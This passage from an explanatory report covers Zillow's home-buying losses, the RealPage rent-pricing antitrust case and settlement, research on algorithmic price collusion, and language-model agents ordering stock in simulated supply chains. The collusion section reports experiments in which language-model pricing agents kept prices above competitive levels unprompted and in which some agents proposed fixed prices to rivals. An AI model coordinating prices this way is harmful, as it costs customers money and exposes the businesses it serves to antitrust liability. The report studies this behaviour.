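Limiting growth would have had a similar effect. If Zillow had capped the growth of its purchases at 25 per cent a quarter after the first quarter of 2021, it would have bought about 2,900 homes in the third quarter, less than a third of the actual number. Either limit means losing homes to rivals when the prices are right. But both work even when the forecast is wrong, and Zillow's forecast was in doubt.

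Pausing purchases in response to early resales comes too late on its own, but it works well with a limit on growth, which keeps the number of homes small until the resale prices are known. Zillow could have stopped buying in a city whenever the first 30 homes at a new price level sold for an average of 2 per cent less than forecast. That average should include unsold homes at their current asking price, because counting only the quick sales would make it look too good.

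Finally, Zillow could have let analysts hold an offer after the add-on. They could not have reviewed every home at 105 a day without many more staff, but the software could have sent them the offers with the largest add-ons. Orchard, another property company, used people for about 30 per cent of its valuation process and whenever there were too few comparable homes, according to The Real Deal. Its chief executive said the system has to identify when it is confident and when it is not.

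### Model error, sales targets or a turning market

Zillow blamed its forecasts, and the market did change quickly. House prices rose much more slowly in the second half of 2021, so offers that assumed rapid growth were too high. Other companies that make instant offers, known as iBuyers, were also affected. Zillow's *Q3 2021 iBuyer Report* shows that the typical gap between purchase and resale prices across all iBuyers fell from 6.7 per cent in the second quarter to 1.8 per cent in the third, a drop of $19,600 on a $400,000 home.

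However, the market alone can't explain why Zillow left. Opendoor and Offerpad, another rival, kept buying when Zillow paused, according to Third Bridge's *Former Senior Director at Zillow Group Inc*. Their later results weaken the inference that they had better models or fewer add-ons. Opendoor lost about $1.4 billion in 2022, when mortgage rates rose sharply and house prices fell in many US cities, and Offerpad also lost money. Both were still buying homes in 2025, but far fewer than in 2021.

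Opendoor's loss supports Barton's view that the business was risky even without Project Ketchup. Zillow also had less reason to continue than its rivals did, because it had a profitable advertising business to protect.

The sales targets probably explain most of the size of Zillow's loss. Zillow sold 8,353 homes in the fourth quarter and lost an average of $24,738 on each, after repair, holding and selling costs but before interest, for a total of about $207 million. At the same loss per home, it would have lost about $46 million on the 1,856 homes it bought in the first quarter. Zillow chose to grow this fast even though it knew its forecasts were behind the market.

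Dividing the loss on each home between the model and the managers is harder. An add-on of 7 per cent on a $400,000 home is $28,000, which is more than the average loss. But the former analyst believed that the add-ons reflected where Zillow's machine-learning team expected prices to be in 60 to 90 days. If so, they were partly a mistaken forecast rather than a deliberate overpayment. Zillow could test this by comparing the model's price, the analyst's price, the add-on and the resale price for each home. If homes without an add-on broke even and similar homes with one lost money, the add-ons caused the losses.

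## RealPage's rent recommendations and competition law

The US government and several states sued RealPage, a Texas software company, in August 2024, accusing it of helping landlords earn more at their tenants' expense by weakening competition between them. They added six large landlords to the case in January 2025. The Department of Justice's amended complaint, *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025), describes the software in detail. Its claims remain allegations because RealPage settled with the federal government before trial.

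### How the software arrived at a rent

RealPage's two main pricing products, YieldStar and its successor AIRM, covered about 3 million apartments. They used data from more than 16 million, because RealPage also collected it through other programs, such as those landlords use to manage leases. For each lease, RealPage received the rent after discounts, the length and the end date. It also knew how many people had visited a building or applied to live there. Public listings show asking rents for vacant apartments, but not what existing tenants pay when they renew.

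Suppose a landlord rents out two-bedroom apartments for $2,000 a month. According to the complaint, the software went through these steps every night:

1. It picked comparable buildings nearby, based on their layouts and past rents.
2. From their signed leases, it calculated the lowest and highest market rents, for example $1,900 and $2,300.
3. It forecast vacancies and applications, and recommended a change if the building was letting apartments faster or slower than planned. If competitors' rents rose, it recommended an increase even when the building was on plan.
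4. It estimated how many tenants the landlord would lose at each possible rent, again using competitors' leases, and set the size of the change.

The next morning, the landlord's property manager set the general rent for two-bedroom apartments. The software then priced each apartment, adjusting for features such as a good view and for how long it had been empty.

The software could recommend a rent above the market maximum but never one below the market minimum. Suppose the minimum is $1,900, and demand would justify $1,850 in half of all weeks and $2,350 in the other half, an average of $2,100. The software would recommend $1,900 and $2,350, an average of $2,125. Under this rule, the lowest rent in an area could fall only if a landlord overrode the software or did not use it.

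The software's adjustments for lease timing, too, could only raise rents. If too many 12-month leases would end in the same month, the software priced 12-month leases higher than 11- or 13-month ones, but it did not lower the rent for leases ending in a quiet month. With a setting that RealPage strongly recommended, this calculation included competitors' lease dates, even if the manager had rejected the recommended rent.

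RealPage said its software used competitors' data in anonymous, aggregated form and that landlords could not see each other's prices, according to Bloomberg Government's *Thoma Bravo’s RealPage Sued by US in Rental Collusion Case*. That does not answer the government's main concern that competitors' data influenced the recommendations, which can happen without any manager seeing the data. RealPage told one landlord that such data could reveal where "we may have a $50 increase instead of a $10 increase".

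### Why refusing took longer than accepting

Managers had until 9:30 each morning to review the recommendations. They could accept all of them at once, but could reject them only one at a time, with "specific business commentary" for each. Keeping the previous day's rent also counted as a rejection. RealPage wanted reasons based on information the model didn't have, such as building work, and not just a preference for another price.

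Asking managers to explain why they rejected a recommendation is sensible, since people add most when they have information the software lacks. But the explanations went to a pricing adviser, usually a RealPage employee. If the adviser disagreed, the dispute went to the manager's boss, so a manager who wanted to cut a rent when the software recommended raising it had to be willing to defend that decision to their boss. Customers of the advisory service also agreed to judge the software by revenue growth rather than occupancy.

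The software could also accept its own recommendations. The default limits on automatic acceptance were changes of 3 per cent a day and 8 per cent a week, although landlords could change the limits or switch automatic acceptance off. These limits restrain a sudden error much better than a steady trend. A $2,000 rent that rose 8 per cent a week would reach $2,721 after four weeks without exceeding them.

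A setting called partial acceptance applied recommendations above the daily limit only up to that limit, without sending them to a person for review. If the software recommended a 5 per cent increase and the limit was 4 per cent, the rent rose by 4 per cent. RealPage trained its advisers to persuade reluctant landlords to switch on automatic acceptance with limits of zero, so that the landlords would then only have to decide how far to widen the limits.

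RealPage answered that its software only suggests prices and that customers accept fewer than half of its suggestions. The government's figures support the second claim. Between January 2017 and June 2023, landlords accepted 40 to 50 per cent of recommendations for new leases, where any final price within 1 per cent of the recommendation counted as accepted. The government replied that more than 85 per cent of final prices were within 5 per cent of the recommendation.

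Neither figure is a good measure of the software's influence on rents. If the software recommends raising a $2,000 rent to $2,060 and the manager refuses, the final price is still only 2.9 per cent below the recommendation, so the refusal is included in the government's 85 per cent. If a manager would have charged $1,950 without the software but settles on $2,030 with it, the decision counts as a rejection in RealPage's figure, even though the rent is $80 more than it would have been. As with the managers who overrode stock and price recommendations, measuring the effect requires a comparison with what people would have charged on their own.

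RealPage rejected the whole case, calling the federal claims "devoid of merit" and its software "pro-competitive technology", according to Fortune (2024). ABC News' *Justice Department accuses RealPage of violating antitrust laws* quotes a statement in which the company called the claims against it "false and misleading".

### The evidence on rents

RealPage told prospective customers that its software helped buildings outperform competitors by 2 to 7 per cent. Even if this sales claim is true, it does not show whether the gain came from better forecasts or weaker competition.

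In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (2024), Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim matched landlords' use of pricing software with US rents and occupancy from 2005 to 2019. Landlords with the software raised rents more than others when the market was strong and cut them more when it was weak. This supports the more favourable reading, that the software simply responds faster to demand. A landlord who notices a change in the market in March rather than June will charge more in a boom and less in a slump.

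However, rents were also higher where more of the competing landlords used such software, which faster responses alone would not obviously explain. Calder-Wang and Kim then compared a model in which each landlord maximises its own profit with one in which landlords using the same software maximise their joint profit. The second model fitted the data better. They estimated that coordination added about $25 a month to the rent of each of about 4.2 million apartments, or roughly $1.3 billion a year in total.

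The White House Council of Economic Advisers built on this work in December 2024 and produced a higher estimate of $70 a month in affected buildings and $3.8 billion in total for 2023. Both estimates depend on a model of how tenants choose between apartments. Landlords also did not adopt the software at random, and those who expected rents to rise may have been more likely to buy it. The evidence that the software changed pricing is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular dollar figure, and $25 a month is only a plausible estimate of the harm.

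### What the settlement changes

RealPage and the federal government proposed a settlement on 24 November 2025. RealPage pays no penalty, admits no wrongdoing and had already made some of the required changes, according to The Real Deal's *RealPage settles DOJ antitrust suit* (2025). The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains the terms.

| Subject | Requirement | What it controls |
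|---|---|---|
| Data for today's rents | Only the owner's own data and public data, with narrow exceptions | Input |
| Data for training models | At least 12 months old and not from active leases | Input |
| Geographic detail | Existing models no narrower than a state, new ones nationwide | Model design |
| Limits on rent changes | As much room below the price floor as above the ceiling, with the percentage set by the landlord | Software design |
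| Automatic acceptance | Each landlord sets its own limits | Software design |
| Rejections | RealPage may not obstruct them or reward acceptance | Approval procedure |
| Advisers and meetings | No sharing of competitors' private data and no discussion of pricing strategies | Input through people |
| Monitoring | An outside monitor for three years, extendable by up to 18 months | Compliance with the rest |

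None of these terms limits rents. RealPage's software may recommend $2,060 for an apartment if it calculates that figure from the building's own vacancies, but not if it uses renewals a competing landlord signed last week. The figure is the same in both cases, so nobody can check compliance by looking at prices. The monitor has to check which data the software used, and the government can inspect the code.

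The rule on the age of data makes the models less useful for following competitors. A model can still use leases that ended last year to learn how tenants tend to respond to a renewal offer, but not to learn what a nearby building charges now. RealPage is also allowed to treat any lease data more than 16 months old as inactive, so it can use some two-year leases while tenants are still paying the rent set in them. This gap is small because only about 7 per cent of US leases run for more than a year.

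The geographic rule has a similar purpose. A model that distinguishes only between states cannot detect when landlords in one part of a city have started to raise rents. The government reasoned that states tend to be larger than the local markets in the case. That reasoning works well for Texas but less well for Rhode Island, which lies entirely within the Providence metropolitan area.

To address its one-sided price range, the software must be able to go below the floor by the same percentage as it can go above the ceiling. If the landlord in the earlier example allows rents up to 5 per cent above the $2,300 ceiling, the software must also be able to recommend rents up to 5 per cent below the $1,900 floor, or as low as $1,805. It could then recommend the $1,850 that weak demand would justify. The software must also calculate the floor and ceiling without competitors' private data.

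The ban on using other owners' private data to set current rents has two main exceptions. If a building has less than two years of history and its owner has nothing comparable, RealPage can use data from a different owner's building in another metropolitan area. RealPage may also make limited use of market surveys from before 30 September 2024. Both exceptions seem unlikely to help neighbouring landlords coordinate.

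The American Antitrust Institute (2026), a nonprofit organisation, submitted a commentary that questions whether the settlement will stop RealPage from acting as an "algorithmic cartel manager". In *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing*, the law firm Taft tells landlords they can continue "mostly with business as usual". That seems too relaxed, since the software loses what RealPage had advertised as an advantage. But competing landlords may still use the same models and software, so the settlement restricts how they share information without ensuring that they compete.

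### Where the cases stand

The government told the court that the settlement resolved its concerns (Perlman, 2026, *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns*). A federal judge in North Carolina approved it in May (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). The settlement lasts seven years from the day the court enters it, but the government can end it after four.

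Some states are still pursuing their claims against RealPage and have asked the court to reject its argument that the federal settlement leaves nothing to decide, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. Strupp's (2026) *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* reports that, in a separate case, a court in Tennessee approved nearly $360 million in settlements with renters. Because of those settlements, five attorneys general can seek fines and injunctions but not compensation for their residents, as Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals* explains. A trial in Washington, D.C., is no longer scheduled for 29 March 2027, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*.

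The federal government has also settled with landlords, and some of these agreements make the customer check the software. Under the Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) for Pinnacle, a large apartment manager, the company may not use outside pricing software that relies on other landlords' private data or pools data from different owners. Pinnacle must also obtain a certificate from the vendor or accept a monitor. The department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) for another landlord, Willow Bridge, is looser in one respect, because it lets the company use any pricing product that meets the terms of RealPage's own settlement.

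### High prices without an agreement

US law forbids competitors from agreeing on prices, but it generally allows a company to set a high price on its own. The government could sue RealPage because it alleged agreements in which landlords gave RealPage their data and promised to use the software as designed. Pricing software can also keep prices high without an agreement or shared data.

Suppose two shops each buy garden hoses for $25 and sell 20 a day at $40, for a daily profit of $300. If one cuts its price to $36, it sells 32 a day and earns $352. Once the other shop matches the cut, each sells 22 and earns $242. The first shop gains $52 a day until its competitor reacts and then loses $58 a day for as long as both prices stay low. Undercutting pays only if

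**T × $52 > M × $58**

where T is the number of days before the competitor reacts and M is the number of days that low prices last afterwards. If low prices last 30 days, the competitor must take more than 33 days to react for the cut to be worthwhile. A shopkeeper who checks prices every few months might be that slow. Software that checks every hour is not, so the first shop has no reason to cut its price, and customers go on paying $40.

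Neither shop has done anything suspicious. Matching a competitor's price is normal, and customers usually like it. But if each shop knows the other will immediately match every price cut, neither will cut its price first.

Pricing software can learn to collude by itself. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues let simple learning programs set prices against each other in a simulated market. The programs learned to charge more than the competitive price. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other responded with a cut of its own, a punishment nobody had programmed, and both then gradually returned to the high price.

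The usual objection was that the programs took far too long to learn to collude, an average of about 850,000 rounds, or 97 years at one price an hour. A company would presumably notice that its software was losing money long before then. Other researchers argued that some of the high prices came from programs that had not explored enough to find a better strategy.

Stronger evidence comes from petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) found that in places with two or three stations, profit margins rose only if all of them adopted the software. If it had merely improved each station's forecasts, a single adopter should have gained too. The researchers had to infer which stations used the software from sudden changes in pricing, so they may have misclassified some.

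### Experiments with language models

The objection about learning time largely does not apply to language models. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had two copies of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. In each round, each model received past prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written earlier. It could not communicate with its competitor, and it was instructed to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion.

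Prices settled well above the competitive level. They were higher when the instructions told the model not to undermine profitability than when the instructions pointed out that lower prices usually sell more. A manager could easily write either sentence without thinking about competition law. Concern about starting a price war often appeared in the models' notes, and the researchers found that it contributed to the high prices. A company should therefore test any change to the wording of a pricing agent's instructions before release, as it would test a software change.

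These experiments had two sellers, stable demand and the same model on both sides, but later work has changed some of these conditions. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), Agrawal, Teo and colleagues simulated a market with several buyers and sellers, and let the sellers message each other in some runs. Communication made the sellers more likely to collude, although this varied between models. In simulations of small shops run by AI agents, some agents have proposed fixed prices to their competitors.

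Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested how well AI agents keep prices high when the agents differ from one another. With identical agents, prices were 22 per cent above the competitive level. The gap fell to 10 per cent when one agent was more patient than the other and to 7 per cent when one had better data. Adding more sellers also broke up the collusion. Using models of different sizes did not break it up, because the smaller model tended to follow the larger one.

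This makes the 2024 result look close to a worst case for ordinary retail, where sellers differ in costs, data and aims. It is less reassuring for markets in which most sellers buy the same product from one vendor, because such a vendor removes the differences that broke up collusion in these experiments. RealPage estimated its share of the market for commercial rent-setting software at 80 per cent or more, and its customers had access to the same pool of data.

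Experiments of this kind don't show how often collusion happens in real markets. A simulated seller has no customers who complain, no sales director who wants to win back market share, and no information about whether its competitor is about to run out of stock.

### State laws on shared software

If two programs reach high prices without an agreement, existing law may offer no remedy. In August 2025 a federal appeals court ruled in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group* that Las Vegas hotels had not restrained competition merely by each licensing the same pricing software. The software did not share confidential data between hotels.

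California's Assembly Bill 325, in effect since 1 January 2026, regulates "common pricing algorithms", meaning any method that two or more companies use and that relies on competitors' data to influence prices. The law forbids using or distributing such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, which was probably illegal already. It also forbids anyone who uses or distributes one from coercing others into adopting its recommended price.

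The second rule makes the design of the approval step legally important. A vendor that penalises customers for rejecting recommendations would clearly be at risk. The risk is less clear for a vendor that only asks for written reasons and refers disputes to the manager's boss, because the law does not define coercion. The law also makes it easier to sue, since a plaintiff no longer has to rule out independent action in the initial complaint.

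New York's law on rent-setting software took effect on 15 December 2025. It covers software that collects data on rents, occupancy or lease dates from several landlords, processes the data and recommends rents or other lease terms. A landlord who knowingly or recklessly sets rents with such software can break the law even without communicating with other landlords.

The New York law covers both public and private data, so RealPage could comply with the federal settlement, which permits the use of public data, and still break New York law. RealPage challenged the law in federal court in November 2025 on free-speech grounds. Both sides have a reasonable case. Landlords have always read each other's advertisements, and banning software from using them may also stop it from recommending lower rents when competitors cut theirs. But the example of the two hose shops involves only public prices,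 so a law limited to private data would not cover it.

### When buying agents coordinate

Competition law protects sellers from groups of buyers in much the same way. Suppose two hardware chains use AI agents to order hoses from the same supplier, which charges $25. If the agents exchange messages and both refuse to pay more than $22, the chains have probably formed an illegal buyers' cartel, just as if their purchasing managers had agreed on that limit.

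A chain would probably have a weak defence if it argued that no employee knew about the deal, because companies are generally responsible for what they authorise others to do on their behalf, and the chain authorised its agent to negotiate. However, courts have little experience with agreements that programs make by themselves, and criminal liability usually depends on what people intended.

If both agents buy from the same platform, the platform could, depending on its design, pass one chain's maximum price to the other without any message between the agents, much as RealPage allegedly did with rents. But if each agent separately decides that $25 is too much, there is no agreement, even though the supplier loses both orders. There is also no agreement when many companies' agents separately rush to one supplier during a shortage.

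A spending cap would not detect any of this, since the hoses get cheaper. The chain would need to block its agent from contacting competitors, save the agent's messages to suppliers, and ask the vendor whether one customer's data can influence another's orders.

### Different prices for different customers

Instacart, a US grocery-delivery company, raises a different problem because its customers can see different prices for the same product. In December 2025, Consumer Reports and two campaign groups published a test in which 437 volunteers checked prices on the app at the same time. About three quarters of the products had more than one price. The price of a dozen eggs from one Washington shop varied between volunteers, from $3.99 to $4.79.

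Instacart said that it and its retail partners had varied prices at random and had not used personal data. Instacart ended the tests later that month. Random variation is a good way to learn how customers respond to prices, but the customers who paid $4.79 did not know they were part of a test.

New York's price-disclosure law has been in effect since 10 November 2025, after a court dismissed a retailers' lawsuit. It requires the notice "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". Shoppers would not necessarily have seen this notice, because none would be due if the prices really were random.

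Comparing screens, as the volunteers did, can show customers that they are being charged unequal prices, but it can't reveal coordinated rents to tenants because everyone sees the same high price.

### Why every price can pass

Suppose ten landlords, each with 1,000 apartments, use the same software, and shared data raise a typical monthly rent from $2,000 to $2,025, the $25 increase that Calder-Wang and Kim estimated. Together, their tenants pay an extra $3 million a year. The increase is still only 1.25 per cent, well within the default daily limit of 3 per cent. The rent is above cost and inside the market range, the manager has approved it, and the audit record is complete.

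More careful reviewers would not help, because they look for prices that could hurt the company, and the extra $25 is income. The landlord can also truthfully say that $2,025 matches the market, since its competitors' rents have risen for the same reason. Fewer tenants leave than the landlord would expect after a rent increase, because the alternatives cost more too, so their feedback is also misleading.

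A useful check has to compare the rents the software recommends with and without other landlords' data. RealPage's monitor, or a careful customer, could run both versions on the same buildings and compare the average rents. A $25 difference would be undetectable in any single rent but easy to see in an average of 10,000.

This test would not catch programs that have learned from public prices not to undercut each other. To detect those, the company would have to test its software in a simulated market where a competitor cuts its price. If the software always matches the cut within an hour and raises its price as soon as the competitor does, neither the competitor nor its customers gain from the cut.

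## Language-model agents that order stock in a simulated supply chain

A company can let an AI agent run a simulated supply chain before letting it place real orders. Several research groups use the beer game for this, a classroom exercise that Jay Forrester of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed in the 1950s to explain puzzling swings in production at General Electric. The game shows students how sensible orders can add up to a badly run supply chain. Researchers have now replaced the students with language models, which can do better than people on average but may place very different orders when given the same sales twice.

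### One order a week

In the beer game, four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Every week, each player decides how many cases of beer to order from the next firm up the line or, at the factory, how many to produce. Orders and deliveries take time, so a case ordered today arrives weeks later. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, and the players may not talk to each other. In a common version, holding a case in stock costs a player 0.50 a week, and owing a case to a buyer costs 1 a week. Customers buy 4 cases a week for four weeks and 8 a week after that.

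Even a smaller change in customer demand can cause large swings in orders. Suppose each firm keeps one week's sales in stock, treats every change in its sales as permanent and receives its deliveries immediately. If customers buy 5 cases instead of 4, the retailer orders 6, 5 to replace what it sold and 1 to raise its stock. The wholesaler has now sold 6 cases instead of 4, so it orders 8.

| | Usual week | First week at 5 | Second week at 5 |
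|---|---|---|---|
| Customers buy | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Retailer orders | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Wholesaler orders | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Distributor orders | 4 | 12 | 0 |
| Factory makes | 4 | 20 | 0 |

Customers bought one more case a week, but the factory made 20 cases one week and none the next. This is an example of the bullwhip effect, in which orders swing more widely at each step away from the customer. If each firm had kept its target stock fixed, it would have reordered exactly what it sold, and the swings would not have grown.

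Delays make the effect worse. Suppose a wholesaler is 20 cases short and delivery takes three weeks. If it ignores what is already on its way, it orders 20 cases a week for three weeks, and 60 cases arrive to fill a gap of 20. This kind of error helped explain why human players did so badly in John Sterman's 1989 experiment, *Modeling Managerial Behavior*. *Experimental Economics and Supply-Chain Management*, a survey of later experiments, also found that players give too little weight to stock on order. In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, Croson and Donohue (2006) found that the bullwhip effect remained even when they told every player how customer demand was distributed and removed the usual operational causes, such as ordering in batches.

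### The same game, thirty times

Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues reported in *When Supply Chains Become Autonomous* that AI agents could run the game at a cost up to 67 per cent lower than student teams. In May 2026 the team published further tests in which the largest reduction was 80 per cent. It also ran the same 25-week game 30 times with each of three models, using identical customer demand and instructions each time.

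| Model | Average cost | Worst run | Standard deviation as share of average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |

A company that looked only at average costs would miss the rare, large losses. GPT-5 mini's worst run cost more than twice its average. The models tested are all small or more than a year old, so these results are weak evidence of how consistent the best current models would be.

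The human benchmark also needs careful interpretation, because a few teams with very high costs raised the average. The players were more than 100 undergraduates at Georgia Tech. Over 20 weeks, 11 student teams had an average cost of 3,207 and a median of 1,735, after the researchers excluded one team whose cost was 208,920. GPT-5 mini, without any extra help, averaged 2,142 over 20 weeks, which is 33 per cent less than the students' average but 23 per cent more than their median.

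The best result is more convincing. A small Qwen model given a spending limit and information about current customer demand averaged 652, lower than the best student team's 696. The paper's text attributes this result to Qwen-3 4B, but its detailed results list Qwen2.5 3B.

Averages are also misleading in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026), which ran 32 games with each of several arrangements of DeepSeek and GPT models. Typical teams of DeepSeek-V3 agents ordered about as erratically as typical human teams in an earlier experiment, with median order variances of 19 and 20. The average variance was 39 for the agents and 8,434 for people because on rare occasions a human team lost control completely, which the agents avoided.

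### When identical runs drift apart

The ordinary bullwhip effect describes how orders vary from week to week within one game. Long's team uses the term "agent bullwhip" for the growth of differences between identical runs. If a wholesaler alternates weekly between ordering 0 and 16 cases, and does the same in every run, its orders swing widely but are perfectly predictable. If it orders 8 cases every week in one run and 12 every week in the next, its orders don't vary within either run, but nobody can predict which amount the company will get.

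To measure this growth, the researchers take one week of the game and compare the variance of two neighbouring firms' orders across all the runs:

**Ψ = variance of the upstream firm's orders ÷ variance of the downstream firm's orders**

Suppose that in week 15, the standard deviation of orders across the 30 runs is 2 cases for the retailer and 4 for the wholesaler. The variances are 4 and 16, so Ψ is 16 ÷ 4 = 4. If the distributor's standard deviation is 6, Ψ between the wholesaler and distributor is 36 ÷ 16 = 2.25, and the variance has grown ninefold from retailer to distributor.

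Differences between runs also grow over time at a single firm. An agent that orders a few cases too many in week 3 has more stock in week 6, so it faces a different decision from then on. In the tests with Qwen-3 4B, the retailer's orders hardly differed between runs, but the distributor's and the factory's differed widely, especially later in the game.

Part of the variation in orders comes from customers and part from the agents. For an order q and customer demand D, the total variance is

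**Var(q) = Var(E[q | D]) + E[Var(q | D)]**

The first term, the demand part, measures how much the average order changes with demand, and the second, the decision part, measures how much orders still vary when demand is the same. Suppose quiet and busy seasons are equally likely, and an agent orders an average of 8 cases in a quiet season and 12 in a busy one, with a standard deviation of 3 in both. The demand part is 4 and the decision part is 9, for a total of 13. More than two thirds of the variance would therefore remain even with a perfect forecast of the season.

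To isolate the effect of the agents' decisions, the researchers fixed customer demand at 4 cases a week in every run. Orders still varied between runs, and this variation still increased further up the supply chain and over time.

A simplified mathematical model shows why small inconsistencies matter. Each firm forecasts its sales and orders up to a target stock, but the target contains a random error with variance σ². If all firms behave alike, the decision part of the variance at the kth firm from the customer is at least

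**2σ² × (1 + Γ + Γ² + … + Γᵏ⁻¹), where Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ² ÷ (2 − λ)**

Here θ is the number of weeks of sales in the target stock, and λ is the weight of the latest order in the forecast. With θ = 3 and λ = 0.2, Γ is 2.6. If the random error at every firm has a standard deviation of one case, the orders vary as follows.

| Firm | Smallest possible variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 2.0 | 1.4 |
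| Wholesaler | 7.2 | 2.7 |
| Distributor | 20.7 | 4.6 |
| Factory | 55.9 | 7.5 |

In this example, errors of about one case at each firm make the factory's output vary by seven or eight cases, even though customers' orders have not changed.

Separate tests of newer models found the same instability. Amar (2026), in *MANGO Arena*, had agents run a four-firm chain for 12 periods, then repeated some of the games with identical settings and customer demand. In one game played by GPT-6 Luna, the variance of the last firm's orders was 8 times that of customer demand in the first run and 134 times in the second, with no technical failures in either. In the second set of runs, a fire at the supplier's plant appeared to make the factory's orders far more erratic, but the first set showed almost no effect. The games were short and used only three patterns of demand, so the exact ratios mean little,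 but the differences between runs show that one run is not enough to judge an ordering agent.

### Budget caps, voting and training

A budget cap, which sets a hard limit on spending, was the simplest remedy that Long's team tested. An agent with customers waiting may place an excessive order, such as 100 cases, and the cap blocks that order before it reaches the next firm. In 20-week games, the cap cut average costs by 25 per cent for GPT-5 mini, 39 per cent for GPT-4o mini and 41 per cent for Llama 4 Maverick, but by only 3 per cent for the Qwen model, which was already performing well. In 25-week games, however, a cap cut costs for Qwen-3 4B by 22 per cent, perhaps because its orders had more time to become excessive.

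The cap in the longer games limited each agent's spending to twice the total customer demand for the whole game. Customers buy 184 cases in 25 weeks, so at a price of 1 per case, each firm could order at most 368 cases. The researchers knew total demand in advance, but a real company would have to estimate it. If sales unexpectedly tripled, a cap based on the old forecast would block orders needed to meet demand.

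A cap on order size prevents few excessive orders if it is set far above normal demand. The software blocked Amar's agents from ordering more than a truckload or spending cash they did not have. But the truck held 60 units and customers bought about 12 per period, so an agent could order five times normal demand without breaking a rule. The limits hardly ever blocked an order, and the swings were still large. Spending limits in company software likewise have to be close enough to normal orders to stop an abnormal one.

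The researchers tried voting by asking the model for 10 or 100 answers to each ordering decision and using the most common one, but the orders varied about as much as before. Using the median answer instead made no real difference. This suggests that the trouble was not only random variation in the model's wording or arithmetic.

The researchers attribute this to the model's lack of a stable ordering policy. It overreacts to waiting customers or neglects stock already on its way, so further answers repeat the same poor reasoning. Near-ties may also contribute. Suppose 51 per cent of the model's answers are to order 8 cases and 49 per cent are to order 20. A vote of 100 answers would still choose 20 about four times in ten, leaving the rest of the chain to handle 12 extra cases. In the mathematical model above, halving the random error at every firm would only halve the variation at the factory,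 which would still be more than five times as large as at the retailer.

Training the model with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning, worked best. The model played a group of games, and GRPO compared each decision with those the same firm made in the same week of the other games. If the costs that followed were 200 in one game and 300 in another, the training made the first decision more likely and the second less likely. Demand varied randomly in the practice games, while the test used the standard jump in demand from 4 cases to 8.

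| Qwen-3 4B, 30 runs of 25 weeks | Average cost | Standard deviation as share of average | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 1,585 | 26% | 2,847 |
| Budget cap | About 1,240 | 12% | About 1,570 |
| Training | 952 | 13% | 1,353 |

Without any training, the cap achieved much of the improvement in the worst run. Adding it to the trained model brought only small further gains.

The training needed experience from all four firms. When the researchers trained a separate model for each firm on that firm's own costs, the chain did worse than with no training. In the successful version, all four firms shared one model. The best form of that training also scored each decision by the firm's own later costs, so the shared experience may matter more than a shared measure of cost. Companies in a hardware supply chain could not easily copy this, because suppliers are unlikely to share the records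 this training would need.

When the agents could see what customers were buying that week, average costs fell by 7 to 38 per cent, depending on the model. Adding five weeks of history and an analysis of how much demand varied helped GPT-4o mini a great deal, but more capable models did worse with the additions than with the current figure alone. Sharing data on stock and deliveries often made the bullwhip effect worse. Jiang and colleagues, however, found that sharing stock data reduced the variance of orders in all four of their main comparisons. They used different models and measured variance instead of cost, so the two results may not conflict. A company would have to test which data help its own agent.

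### A typhoon warning that may be wrong

Language models should have an advantage over formulas when something unusual happens, because they can read a warning. Joo, Cheon and Lee (2026), in *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*, tested this in a version of the beer game with daily orders. In their version, an overseas factory ships through a port to an importer, which supplies a wholesaler, which supplies a retailer.

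On day 11, all four firms receive a warning that a typhoon has a 50 per cent chance of closing the port. On day 15, an update raises the chance to 70 per cent or lowers it to 30 per cent. On day 16, the port authority announces whether the port will close, and any closure lasts from day 17 to day 19. The stated probabilities are accurate. An order takes four days to arrive, so the importer must order on day 11 or 12 to build up stock before a closure.

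A formula gives a reference for how much extra to order. Customers buy an average of 4 units a day, so a three-day closure delays 12 units. If the probability of a closure is 50 per cent, the expected shortage is 0.5 × 12 = 6 units. Of the formulas tested over 1,000 simulated patterns of demand, the one with the lowest average cost added half of this, 3 units, and only at the importer. It lowered the average cost by just about 1 per cent.

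Joo and colleagues ran four recent models on 10 of these demand patterns. In the table, a reaction of 1 means the chain ordered as many extra units as a formula that covers the whole expected shortage would order.

| Who places the orders | Cost in normal weather | Reaction when the update raised the risk | Effect of warnings on average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best formula | 593 | 0.5 | −7.8 |
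| GPT-6.1 Terra | 618 | 0.9 | +17.0 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 686 | 1.8 | +26.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 852 | 3.3 | +61.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1,051 | 2.4 | +169.4 |

The warnings raised costs in the two Claude models' supply chains on all 10 demand patterns, but the increases for the two GPT models could be due to chance. Even when the port did close, none of the four models did measurably better with the warning than without it.

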